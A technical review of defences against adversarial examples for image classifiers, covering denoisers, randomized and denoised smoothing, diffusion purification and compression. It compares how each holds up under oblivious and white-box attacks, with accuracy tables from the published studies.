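Athalye and Carlini say that testing a defence against an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know the defence exists, is not enough. Carlini and Wagner had defined this attacker only as an extremely weak test case, to show that some defences failed even against it. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that even a black-box attacker may know there is a denoiser and lack only its weights. In their experience, defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too. MagNet fits that pattern, since an attacker broke it without having its weights.

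HGD is a less clear case. Uesato and colleagues broke it in the white-box setting but still list it as real progress against black-box attacks, citing the 2017 competition that Liao and colleagues' team won. Attackers in that competition knew they would face defences but not which ones. The winning system still scored poorly against its most damaging attack, even though that attacker had no access to the system, which is a reason for caution.

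Some researchers still use the weaker, non-adaptive threat model, in which the attack is computed without the purifier. Chen and Lu call this setting the practical one, and their purifier MAEP scored 88.7% in it on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Their results table compares this with 60.1% for an adversarially trained classifier. The comparison is uneven because AutoAttack had full access to the adversarially trained system, but in the system with MAEP it had access only to the classifier. MAEP also scored lower under projected gradient descent, at 86.2%, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. An attack's strength against a bare classifier is evidently a poor guide to its strength after purification.

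A defence that stops one oblivious attack may not stop another. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the undefended classifiers with a method that tends to make large changes to a few pixels. About 90% of the resulting MNIST images and 80% of the CIFAR-10 images got past MagNet. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, which Meng and Chen had used, at most 10% and 52% got past. Larger autoencoders and extra detectors helped but did not stop the new attack.

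Lu and colleagues had to train their own version of MagNet and could not reproduce the published results. The attack success rate they found, 52%, is much higher than Meng and Chen's figures implied, which was below 20% at every setting of the attack. Some of this difference may come from the trained models, though the large gap between the two attacks was measured on the same models.

An oblivious test supports only the claim that a denoiser repairs the particular perturbations in the test. Carlini and Wagner sensibly suggest that defenders who want to claim more, without running a full white-box attack, should at least test against an attacker who has trained a copy of the same defence.

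### Training against attacks on the whole system

HGD trained on attacks that Liao and colleagues had computed once, without the denoiser. Li and colleagues instead computed new attacks at every training step, through the current denoiser and the classifier together. The classifier f stays fixed, and training changes only the denoiser D:

min_D E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(D(x + δ), y) + λ · d(D(x), x) ]

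The maximum represents an attacker who knows both networks and chooses the perturbation δ that causes the highest classification loss J. Projected gradient descent approximates this perturbation. The outer minimum then adjusts the denoiser to minimise the loss that the perturbation causes. Because the attacks change as the denoiser changes, the denoiser cannot rely on incidental patterns in a fixed training set.

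The last term, weighted by λ, is the difference d between a clean image and the denoiser's version of it, measured as the cross-entropy between their pixel values. Li and colleagues added it because training on attacks alone could lower accuracy on clean images. They needed the term on CIFAR-10, where they set λ to 1, but not on MNIST, where they set it to 0.

For MNIST they used the small autoencoder described at the start, which is narrow only in resolution and has no lateral connections. For CIFAR-10 they used a U-net whose encoder has five convolutional layers, with channels rising from 32 to 512. Unlike DUNET, this U-net outputs the image directly instead of subtracting an estimate of the noise.

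In training, Li and colleagues limited the attacks to perturbations of 0.3 and 40 steps on MNIST, and to 8/255 and 10 steps on CIFAR-10. The tests used the same limits and 1,000 images per attack. Li and colleagues compared their denoiser with HGD, an adversarially trained classifier and Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image a generative network can produce. The table gives white-box results for MNIST.

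| Attack | Li and colleagues' denoiser | HGD | Defense-GAN | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 96.9% | 57.1% | 87.8% | 98.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 94.8% | 1.3% | 44.0% | 97.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 82.7% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 93.0% |

Accuracy under projected gradient descent was 94.8% with the new training method, compared with 1.3% for HGD. The architectures also differ, but HGD's failures elsewhere suggest that the training method is the more likely cause of the improvement. The attacker no longer gained much from knowing about the denoiser, since accuracy was only slightly higher, at 97.1%, when the attacker didn't know about it.

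The last row has to be read differently from the others because the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation but has no fixed limit on its size. In principle it can always succeed, if necessary by turning the image into a different digit. An accuracy of 82.7% means the search failed on most images, which may reflect the attack's settings as much as the strength of the defence.

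### The price on CIFAR-10

Results on small photographs were much weaker. In this table, the 8/255 limit applies to the fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks.

| Attack | No denoiser | Li and colleagues' denoiser, oblivious | Li and colleagues' denoiser, white-box | HGD, white-box | Adversarially trained classifier, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
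| Fast gradient sign | 22.6% | 63.1% | 50.8% | 18.1% | 52.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.4% | 62.8% | 43.6% | 9.7% | 48.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0% | 62.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under projected gradient descent, the denoiser's accuracy came within 5 points of the adversarially trained classifier's, without any change to the classifier it protected. However, the denoiser lowered clean accuracy by 25.7 points, compared with 18.1 for adversarial training. If every attack were white-box like this one, the denoiser would give more correct answers than no defence only when at least 44% of the images were adversarial. The threshold for the adversarially trained classifier is about 32%.

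Lateral connections did not prevent the loss of clean accuracy. HGD, also a U-net, kept 83.3% clean accuracy in front of the same classifier, so most of the loss probably comes from the training objective rather than blur. To resist every perturbation within the limit, the system has to ignore evidence that an attacker could fake, some of which helps to classify clean images. The adversarially trained classifier, which has no denoiser, also loses clean accuracy.

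The white-box figures are probably somewhat too high. An undefended classifier kept 10.4% accuracy under the 10-step attack, whereas Chen and Lu's undefended CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 0% at the same limit. A stronger attack would presumably lower the 43.6% and the 48.2% as well. The oblivious column shows almost no loss from any attack, although the white-box version of projected gradient descent removes another 19 points.

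### Using one trained denoiser for several classifiers

The extra resources this training requires would be easier to justify if one denoiser could protect many classifiers. Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They trained one denoiser with a convolutional classifier, X, and another with X and two other classifiers, A and B. They then put each denoiser in front of different classifiers and attacked each combination with full knowledge of both the denoiser and the classifier.

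| Classifier protected | Clean, trained with X | Projected gradient descent, trained with X | Clean, trained with X, A and B | Projected gradient descent, trained with X, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| B | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% | 93.8% |
| C | 96.5% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| D | 79.7% | 71.8% | 95.0% | 85.4% |

Neither denoiser was trained with classifiers C or D. D has no convolutional layers, which probably explains why its accuracy was so low with the denoiser trained with X alone, even on clean digits. Training with three classifiers raised D's clean accuracy by 15 points, although all three were convolutional. Li and colleagues left the same test on CIFAR-10 to future work, so these results cover only the dataset on which the method already worked well.

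### When the classifier is already robust

Many model owners concerned about white-box attacks would start with an adversarially trained classifier and might add a denoiser for extra protection. Liao and colleagues found that adding the denoiser helped against attacks computed without it.

The effect reverses against attackers who know about the denoiser. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed several denoisers in front of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and the other with a variant called TRADES. They then attacked the full systems at 8/255.

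| Denoiser | AutoAttack, TRADES classifier | Projected gradient descent, classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 43.3% |
| APE-GAN | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| HGD | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| VGG-based purifier | 18.5% | 13.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues' denoiser (JATP) | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The three older denoisers removed between a third and four fifths of the classifier's robustness. Zhou and colleagues call this the robustness degradation effect. It occurred even with the VGG-based purifier, which has no direct connection from input to output. The loss did not show in clean accuracy, which for the second classifier was 82.4% without a denoiser and between 82.4% and 82.6% with each of the three.

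HGD's true robustness with the TRADES classifier must be lower than the 17.4% in the table. Plain projected gradient descent, which should be a weaker attack than AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 13.8%, so AutoAttack failed on some images where a successful attack was possible.

Zhou and colleagues identify two causes. The older denoisers had trained on attacks that did not take the denoiser into account, and nothing in their training made them stable. The instability was visible in the images, where denoising increased the average distance between attacked images and the clean originals from 7.5 to 18.7, measured as a sum of absolute differences. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same thing with APE-GAN. Retraining APE-GAN and HGD on attacks against the full system helped considerably but did not restore all the lost robustness.

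Their own method, JATP, therefore changes both the training attacks and the loss. With the denoiser in place, each attack pushes the classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image, without using the correct label, which prevents label leaking. The loss is the sum of the classification error on the attacked image, the difference between the clean and attacked images' internal features, and the pixel error. The feature difference has more weight when the system gives the correct label a low probability on the clean image. As in Li and colleagues' method, training updates only the denoiser.

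JATP repaired the damage but did not add robustness. With the TRADES classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.9 points lower than for the classifier alone. With three other robust classifiers, not used to train the denoiser, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 1.6 to 1.8 points lower than without the denoiser, and clean accuracy was 0.3 to 1.3 points higher. Removing the pixel error from the loss mainly hurt transfer to other classifiers, while removing either of the other two terms greatly reduced robustness.

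All of Zhou and colleagues' classifiers were already robust, so their results leave open how well JATP would protect an ordinary classifier, which is what most people want a denoiser for. The results do settle one part of the dispute over oblivious tests. Besides misjudging the size of a benefit, such a test can show a benefit when the denoiser has made the system weaker against an informed attacker.

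### Tests since 2025

Recent work has not made white-box testing routine. Neither Song and colleagues nor Pramanick and colleagues report such a test of their late-2025 denoisers.

*FlowPure* (2025) tests a purifier against both attackers who are unaware of it and attackers who know it fully. The purifier learns to move images gradually from one distribution to another. It has a deterministic version trained on known attacks and a version with random noise trained on Gaussian noise. The deterministic version gave the best results against unaware attackers, with no loss of clean accuracy, but the random version outperformed earlier purifiers under fully informed white-box attacks. A designer who tested only against unaware attackers would therefore have chosen the wrong version for white-box attacks.

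Many published denoisers have no independent white-box result, and this should not count in their favour. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They explain that many others remain untested because researchers seldom consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. Testing is also often impractical. The team selected 211 papers that proposed distinct defences and came with code, but after several hours of work on each, they could run the code from only 46.

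A benchmark built from these defences tests whether AI agents can break them without help. In March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the real implementations, and another reached 75% on a set of 24 simplified ones. These agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much more capable systems have since replaced. As attacks become easier to develop, a defender has less reason to hope that nobody will bother to attack the denoiser along with the classifier.

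## Can random noise or compression limit information better than a narrow layer?

Random noise has worked better than a narrow layer if a strong denoiser restores the image afterwards. The defender adds enough noise to mask a small perturbation, then removes as much of it as possible before classification. By repeating this many times and taking a vote, the defender can guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain length will change the answer, even if the attacker knows every weight. Without the vote there is no guarantee, and better attacks have lowered the accuracy of one such defence on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 43%. Most compression methods fail against informed attackers, and the best resist them only partly.

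### Less precision in every direction

Suppose a Gaussian number with variance v reaches the denoiser with independent Gaussian noise of variance s added to it. The noisy number then carries

½ log₂(1 + v/s)

bits of information about the original. A number with the same variance but a different distribution carries no more than this. For a variance of 1, the limit is 1.73 bits when the noise has a variance of 0.1, and 0.5 bits when it has a variance of 1. Nothing computed from the noisy number can contain more, however wide the network. A U-net's lateral connections can therefore copy every feature of a noisy image to the decoder, because the noise has already limited what those features carry.

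The four-number example shows how adding noise differs from compression. The table compares noise of variance 1 with the earlier code for squared error, which also had a variance threshold of 1.

| Number | Variance | Bits left by the noise | Bits kept by the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Second | 4 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Third | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |

The code drops the label along with the third number, whereas noise makes all four numbers less precise but leaves some of each.

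Random noise still can't separate an attack from the label when both lie in the same direction. A classifier that sees one noisy copy of the third number is right on 75% of clean inputs and 59% of attacked ones. With noise of variance 0.1, the figures are 90% and 63%, and without noise they are 100% and 62%. Here the noise lowers clean accuracy by at least 10 points and raises accuracy under attack by at most one point.

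Photographs have many more directions. An ImageNet picture has 150,528, one for each pixel value. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5 leaves at most 0.16 bits per value, or up to 24,000 bits per picture, while a label among 1,000 categories needs only 10. The noise is much more restrictive along any single direction, such as the one an attacker chooses. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the noisy picture by one standard deviation, which can change the probability of any answer by at most 38 percentage points. But changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, or 12 standard deviations, and noise of this size provides almost no guarantee against it.

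The noise has to be added to the input, before the network processes it, because the perturbation there is still within the attacker's limit. Alemi and colleagues added noise to a code in the middle of a classifier, where the earlier layers may already have amplified a small perturbation into a large one.

### Voting over noisy copies

In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the defender makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

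R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.25 and the two labels get 90% and 10% of the votes, the certified radius R is 0.32.

The formula follows from how much the noise distributions around the original and perturbed images overlap. Moving the image by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most d/σ each, so the leading label stays ahead until d reaches R. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker chose the perturbation, so it also covers white-box attacks. In practice, the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

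In the four-number example, if the third number is 0.8 and σ is 1, about 79% of noisy copies are positive and 21% are negative. The formula then gives R = ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, which is exactly how far the attacker must move the number to change its sign. Smoothing adds no robustness here because the classifier's boundary is already in the right place. It can help a deep network whose boundary is too close to an image.

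Voting also weakens the information limit. Together, N noisy copies of a Gaussian number carry ½ log₂(1 + Nv/s) bits about it, where v is the variance of the number and s is the variance of the noise. If v and s are both 1, a single copy carries 0.5 bits and 10,000 copies carry 6.6 bits. The guarantee therefore holds because a small shift has a limited effect on each vote, not because the copies together carry too little information.

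### A denoiser for noise that the defender chose

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so their predictions across the noisy copies vary too much to certify much robustness. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and passed each noisy copy through a denoiser first.

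The denoiser now has to handle noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows exactly. It only has to make the classifier's votes agree, which doesn't require recognising an attack.

Salman and colleagues compared two training losses. One is the squared error between the denoised image and the clean one. The other, which they call the stability objective, is

E[ ℓ( F(D(x + δ)), f(x) ) ]

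Here δ is random Gaussian noise, D is the denoiser, F gives the classifier's probabilities, f(x) is the label it predicts for the clean image and ℓ is cross-entropy. The loss is small when the classifier gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean image. Like the HGD loss, it uses the classifier's responses and needs no true labels, but the training images contain random noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

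The stability loss gave better certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated limit. It also left strange artefacts in the pictures, as HGD did. On CIFAR-10, training with this loss from the start worked best. On ImageNet that would have taken too much computing, so the team trained first on squared error and then on the stability loss. The table gives the ImageNet results for ResNet-50 classifiers, with clean accuracy in brackets.

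| System | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Denoiser trained without access to the classifier | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) | 4% (30%) |
| Denoiser trained with access to the classifier | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | 6% (38%) |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) | 29% (50%) |

The denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% for perturbations of length up to 0.5, but a classifier trained on noise did much better. The gap was small on CIFAR-10, where the denoiser reached 56% and the noise-trained classifier 59% at a length of 0.25. Access to the classifier made little difference on ImageNet, because a denoiser trained with one ResNet also worked for another. The team used this approach to certify four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai,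 without access to their models.

These denoisers were DnCNN and MemNet, not U-nets, so the experiment doesn't test lateral connections. It does show that a denoiser without a narrow layer can support a guarantee, because DnCNN keeps full resolution throughout.

The form of the noise can matter as much as the information it leaves. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, studied uniform noise, which guards against attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes. If the noise ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, two thirds of the noisy pixel values carry no information about the original, but the classifier must learn to ignore them across a wide range. Their alternative replaces all of these values with 0.5 and keeps the same information about each pixel. It certified 36% of CIFAR-10 images against a total change of up to 4.0, compared with 27% for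 ordinary uniform noise. Some of the gain came from replacing random sampling with an exact count, but at high noise levels most of it came from the clearer representation. Adding a denoiser like Salman and colleagues' to ordinary uniform noise did not eliminate the difference.

### Diffusion models make the guarantee stronger

Denoised smoothing needs a denoiser that can handle heavy Gaussian noise, and diffusion models learn to remove such noise. For years most image diffusion models used a U-net to do this. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of length up to 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method.

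A diffusion model expects images in which the clean picture has been scaled down by √ᾱ, where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The defender picks the step at which ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5, and scales the noisy copy to match. The model estimates the noise, and the defender subtracts it and undoes the scaling. If the true noise is σε and the estimate is σε̂, the result is

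x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

One step is enough, and Carlini and colleagues preferred it to the usual long series of steps, which is slower and accumulates errors. Like DUNET's shortcut, the formula copies the input to the output, so a perturbation in x can survive the restoration. The guarantee still holds if it does, because it depends only on the outcome of the votes.

The leftover error σ(ε − ε̂) grows with the noise and makes the denoised images differ from those the classifier trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore retrained the classifier on denoised images. For each training image, they searched for noise that the diffusion model misestimated in the way that most misled the classifier, rather than using only random noise. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy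 in brackets.

| Classifier behind the diffusion model | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% (73%) | 54% (73%) | 40% (73%) |
| Retrained on random denoised images | 68% (76%) | 59% (76%) | 49% (76%) |
| Retrained on the most confusing ones | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 56% (79%) |

The first row uses the 2022 method but falls 9 points short of the published 71%, probably because of a smaller classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the gap between 74% and 68% is six images. Their CIFAR-10 test, on 500 images, showed a difference in the same direction, with 62.8% against 57.0% at a length of 0.5. An unchanged classifier scored only 45.2% on CIFAR-10, so most of the benefit on small images required retraining. A method that uses no denoiser and trains the classifier on attacks against the vote reached 63.4%. Diffusion scored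 highest only at larger lengths, where the noise is heavier.

A guarantee at a length of 0.5 is also modest. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by a third of one 8-bit step. Longer guarantees need more noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, even a unanimous vote can't certify an image against perturbations longer than 3.2σ.

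### Purification without a vote

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses the same kind of model but offers no guarantee. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, removes the noise by running the diffusion model backwards in many small steps, and passes the result to the classifier. Researchers usually test it against perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which are far larger than smoothing can certify.

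An attack on DiffPure needs a gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate calculations takes more memory than most graphics processors have. The DiffPure paper used an adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient with little memory, and described the result as full gradients. *NADD* (2026) notes that these gradients are not exact and can make a defence look stronger than it is.

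Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating each step when the gradient reached it. This took about twice as long, but GPU memory use no longer grew with the number of steps. Because the purifier is random, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs, then scored the finished attacks on the average output of 50 fresh runs. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

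| How the attacker got the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA, which substitutes the gradient of a simpler function | 86.1% |
| Adjoint method, as DiffPure's designers reported | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack, as Du and colleagues re-measured it | 61.6% |
| Exact gradients | 42.8% |

The defence is the same in every row, so the 43-point spread comes almost entirely from the quality of the test. On ImageNet, testing with exact gradients lowered accuracy from the reported 40.9% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.4% to 34% with another, though Du and colleagues tested only 100 images. More randomness does not necessarily give more protection, since the accuracy of a purifier that takes 1,500 random steps guided by a different kind of model fell from 54.9% to 6.1% on CIFAR-10.

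Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. DiffAttack's designers reported an accuracy of 46.9%, well below the 61.6% in the table. Du and colleagues explain that an attack can appear to succeed because one random run misclassifies the image, even though most runs classify it correctly.

BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because it usually assumes the purifier returns its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* notes that this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean picture. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures a great deal, so the substitute gradient misleads the attacker.

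This makes some recent claims hard to judge. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method, but under a 20-step BPDA attack. Its purifier differs from DiffPure, so BPDA may be a more reliable test for it than for DiffPure, but only a test with exact gradients could establish that.

The length of the attack also matters. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. Continuing a fully informed attack to 180 steps on 20 shopping pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5. With so few pages, the 15-point drop could really be between 2.5 and 30 points.

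DiffPure does much better when the perturbation is short enough for the added noise to mask it. Du and colleagues measured 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against exact-gradient attacks of length 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% at the same length with a different classifier. Some gap is normal because a certified figure is a guaranteed minimum, whereas a measured one can overstate robustness.

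### Does the noise or the restoration protect the classifier?

In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The attack raised the system's error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%, measured at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

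A diffusion purifier reduced the error under attack to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it gave an error of 4.05% and took about a tenth of the computing time. Scaling the recording as the purifier does, but without adding noise, left the error at 69.35%. When more noise was added, removing it raised the error slightly, from 5.95% to 7.00%.

Almost all the protection therefore came from the noise. The attack was oblivious, so the result doesn't show what would stop an informed attacker. The result also depends on the speaker-recognition system tolerating some noise. The ordinary ImageNet classifier in Salman and colleagues' test did not tolerate it, and could certify only 4% of images without a denoiser. For such a classifier, the denoiser mainly recovers the accuracy lost to the noise.

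### Compression as a limit in bits

A compressed file of n bits can represent at most 2ⁿ different images, so compression sets an explicit limit on information, which a narrow layer does not. The aim is to leave too few bits to encode the perturbation.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this on ImageNet by compressing and decompressing each image before a ResNet-50 classified it. Some of their compression methods minimise the difference from the original. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that the decompressed images have the same statistics as natural ones. The level of realism is adjustable in MRIC and CRDR, while HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of the Hyperprior method. They tried several informed attacks on most of the methods, and the table gives accuracy under the most damaging one at 4/255.

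| Method | Clean, low realism | Clean, high realism | Attacked, low realism | Attacked, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 78.7% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 11.8% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | – | 5.2% | – |
| ELIC | 60.0% | – | 16.4% | – |
| CRDR | 46.0% | 61.7% | 16.3% | 34.5% |
| MRIC | 52.8% | 63.1% | 26.7% | 39.0% |

Hyperprior compression first seemed immune, with 78.8% accuracy under an ordinary white-box attack. But the attack worked equally well when random numbers replaced Hyperprior's gradients, so those gradients were useless to the attacker. Räber and colleagues then trained a U-net to imitate the compression and used the U-net's gradients instead, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

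The high-realism settings were more robust, but the attacks in the table used only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 images, 400 steps lowered CRDR from 36.1% to 19.2% at high realism and from 16.2% to 7.7% at low realism. At 8/255, even the high-realism version fell to 6.5%.

Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realism helps. Natural-looking images stay within the range of images the classifier was trained on. A realistic decoder also generates plausible detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree, which obscures the adversarial noise. They checked whether realism helps only by hiding the gradients, and found the classifier's loss about equally uneven at both realism settings. It was about six times as uneven as without compression, so both settings may still partly hide the gradients.

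Part of the benefit of realistic decoding is better clean accuracy. A decoder trained to minimise error blurs the picture, while a realistic one produces a single sharp version. MRIC can do either from a code of the same size, and the realistic setting raised clean accuracy by 10 points, so some of the accuracy that a narrow code loses can be recovered without extra information. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole benefit, because under the 400-step attack CRDR also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy at high realism (31%) than at low realism (17%).

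Räber and colleagues note that their set-up has no explicit information bottleneck and that the size of the compressed file plays no critical role in it. Their results compare kinds of reconstruction, so they don't show how many bits a defence should keep. Compression also didn't help classifiers that were already robust. Placing CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench lowered accuracy every time, much as older denoisers did in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

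### What each limit costs on clean images

The table compares the ImageNet results. In every row except the first, either the attacker knew about the defence or the result is a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow layer (Liao and colleagues' autoencoder) | 58.3% | 51.4%, oblivious, 4/255 |
| Noise, DnCNN or MemNet, vote | 60% | 33%, guaranteed, length 0.5 |
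| Noise, diffusion model, vote | 73% | 62%, guaranteed, length 0.5 |
| Noise, diffusion model, no guarantee | 77% | 22%, exact gradients, 4/255 |
| Compression (CRDR, high realism) | 62.0% | 19.2%, 400 steps, 4/255 |

The classifiers differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The narrow layer lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. Diffusion without a guarantee lowered it by about 13 points, from 90% on the test images without a defence, and withstood an informed attacker to some degree. Noise with an older denoiser lowered accuracy about as much as the narrow layer did. The quality of the denoiser evidently matters a great deal, and a stronger one also lets the defender add more noise for the same loss of accuracy.

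The advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's 42.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255 nearly matches the 43.6% that Li and colleagues' U-net reached under a much weaker attack. DiffPure lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%, while the U-net lowered it by 26 points. Reaching 93.3% takes 50 runs per image, and a single run gives 89.0%. Extra runs don't always improve clean accuracy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses very heavy noise on ImageNet, taking five votes instead of one lowered it but raised certified accuracy.

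Diffusion defences need a lot of computing time to achieve their accuracy. DiffPure's designers consider it too slow for real-time use. Räber and colleagues report that a later diffusion purifier takes over an hour to process 100 images on a single graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. A certificate based on 10,000 noisy copies requires running both the denoiser and the classifier 10,000 times for every image.
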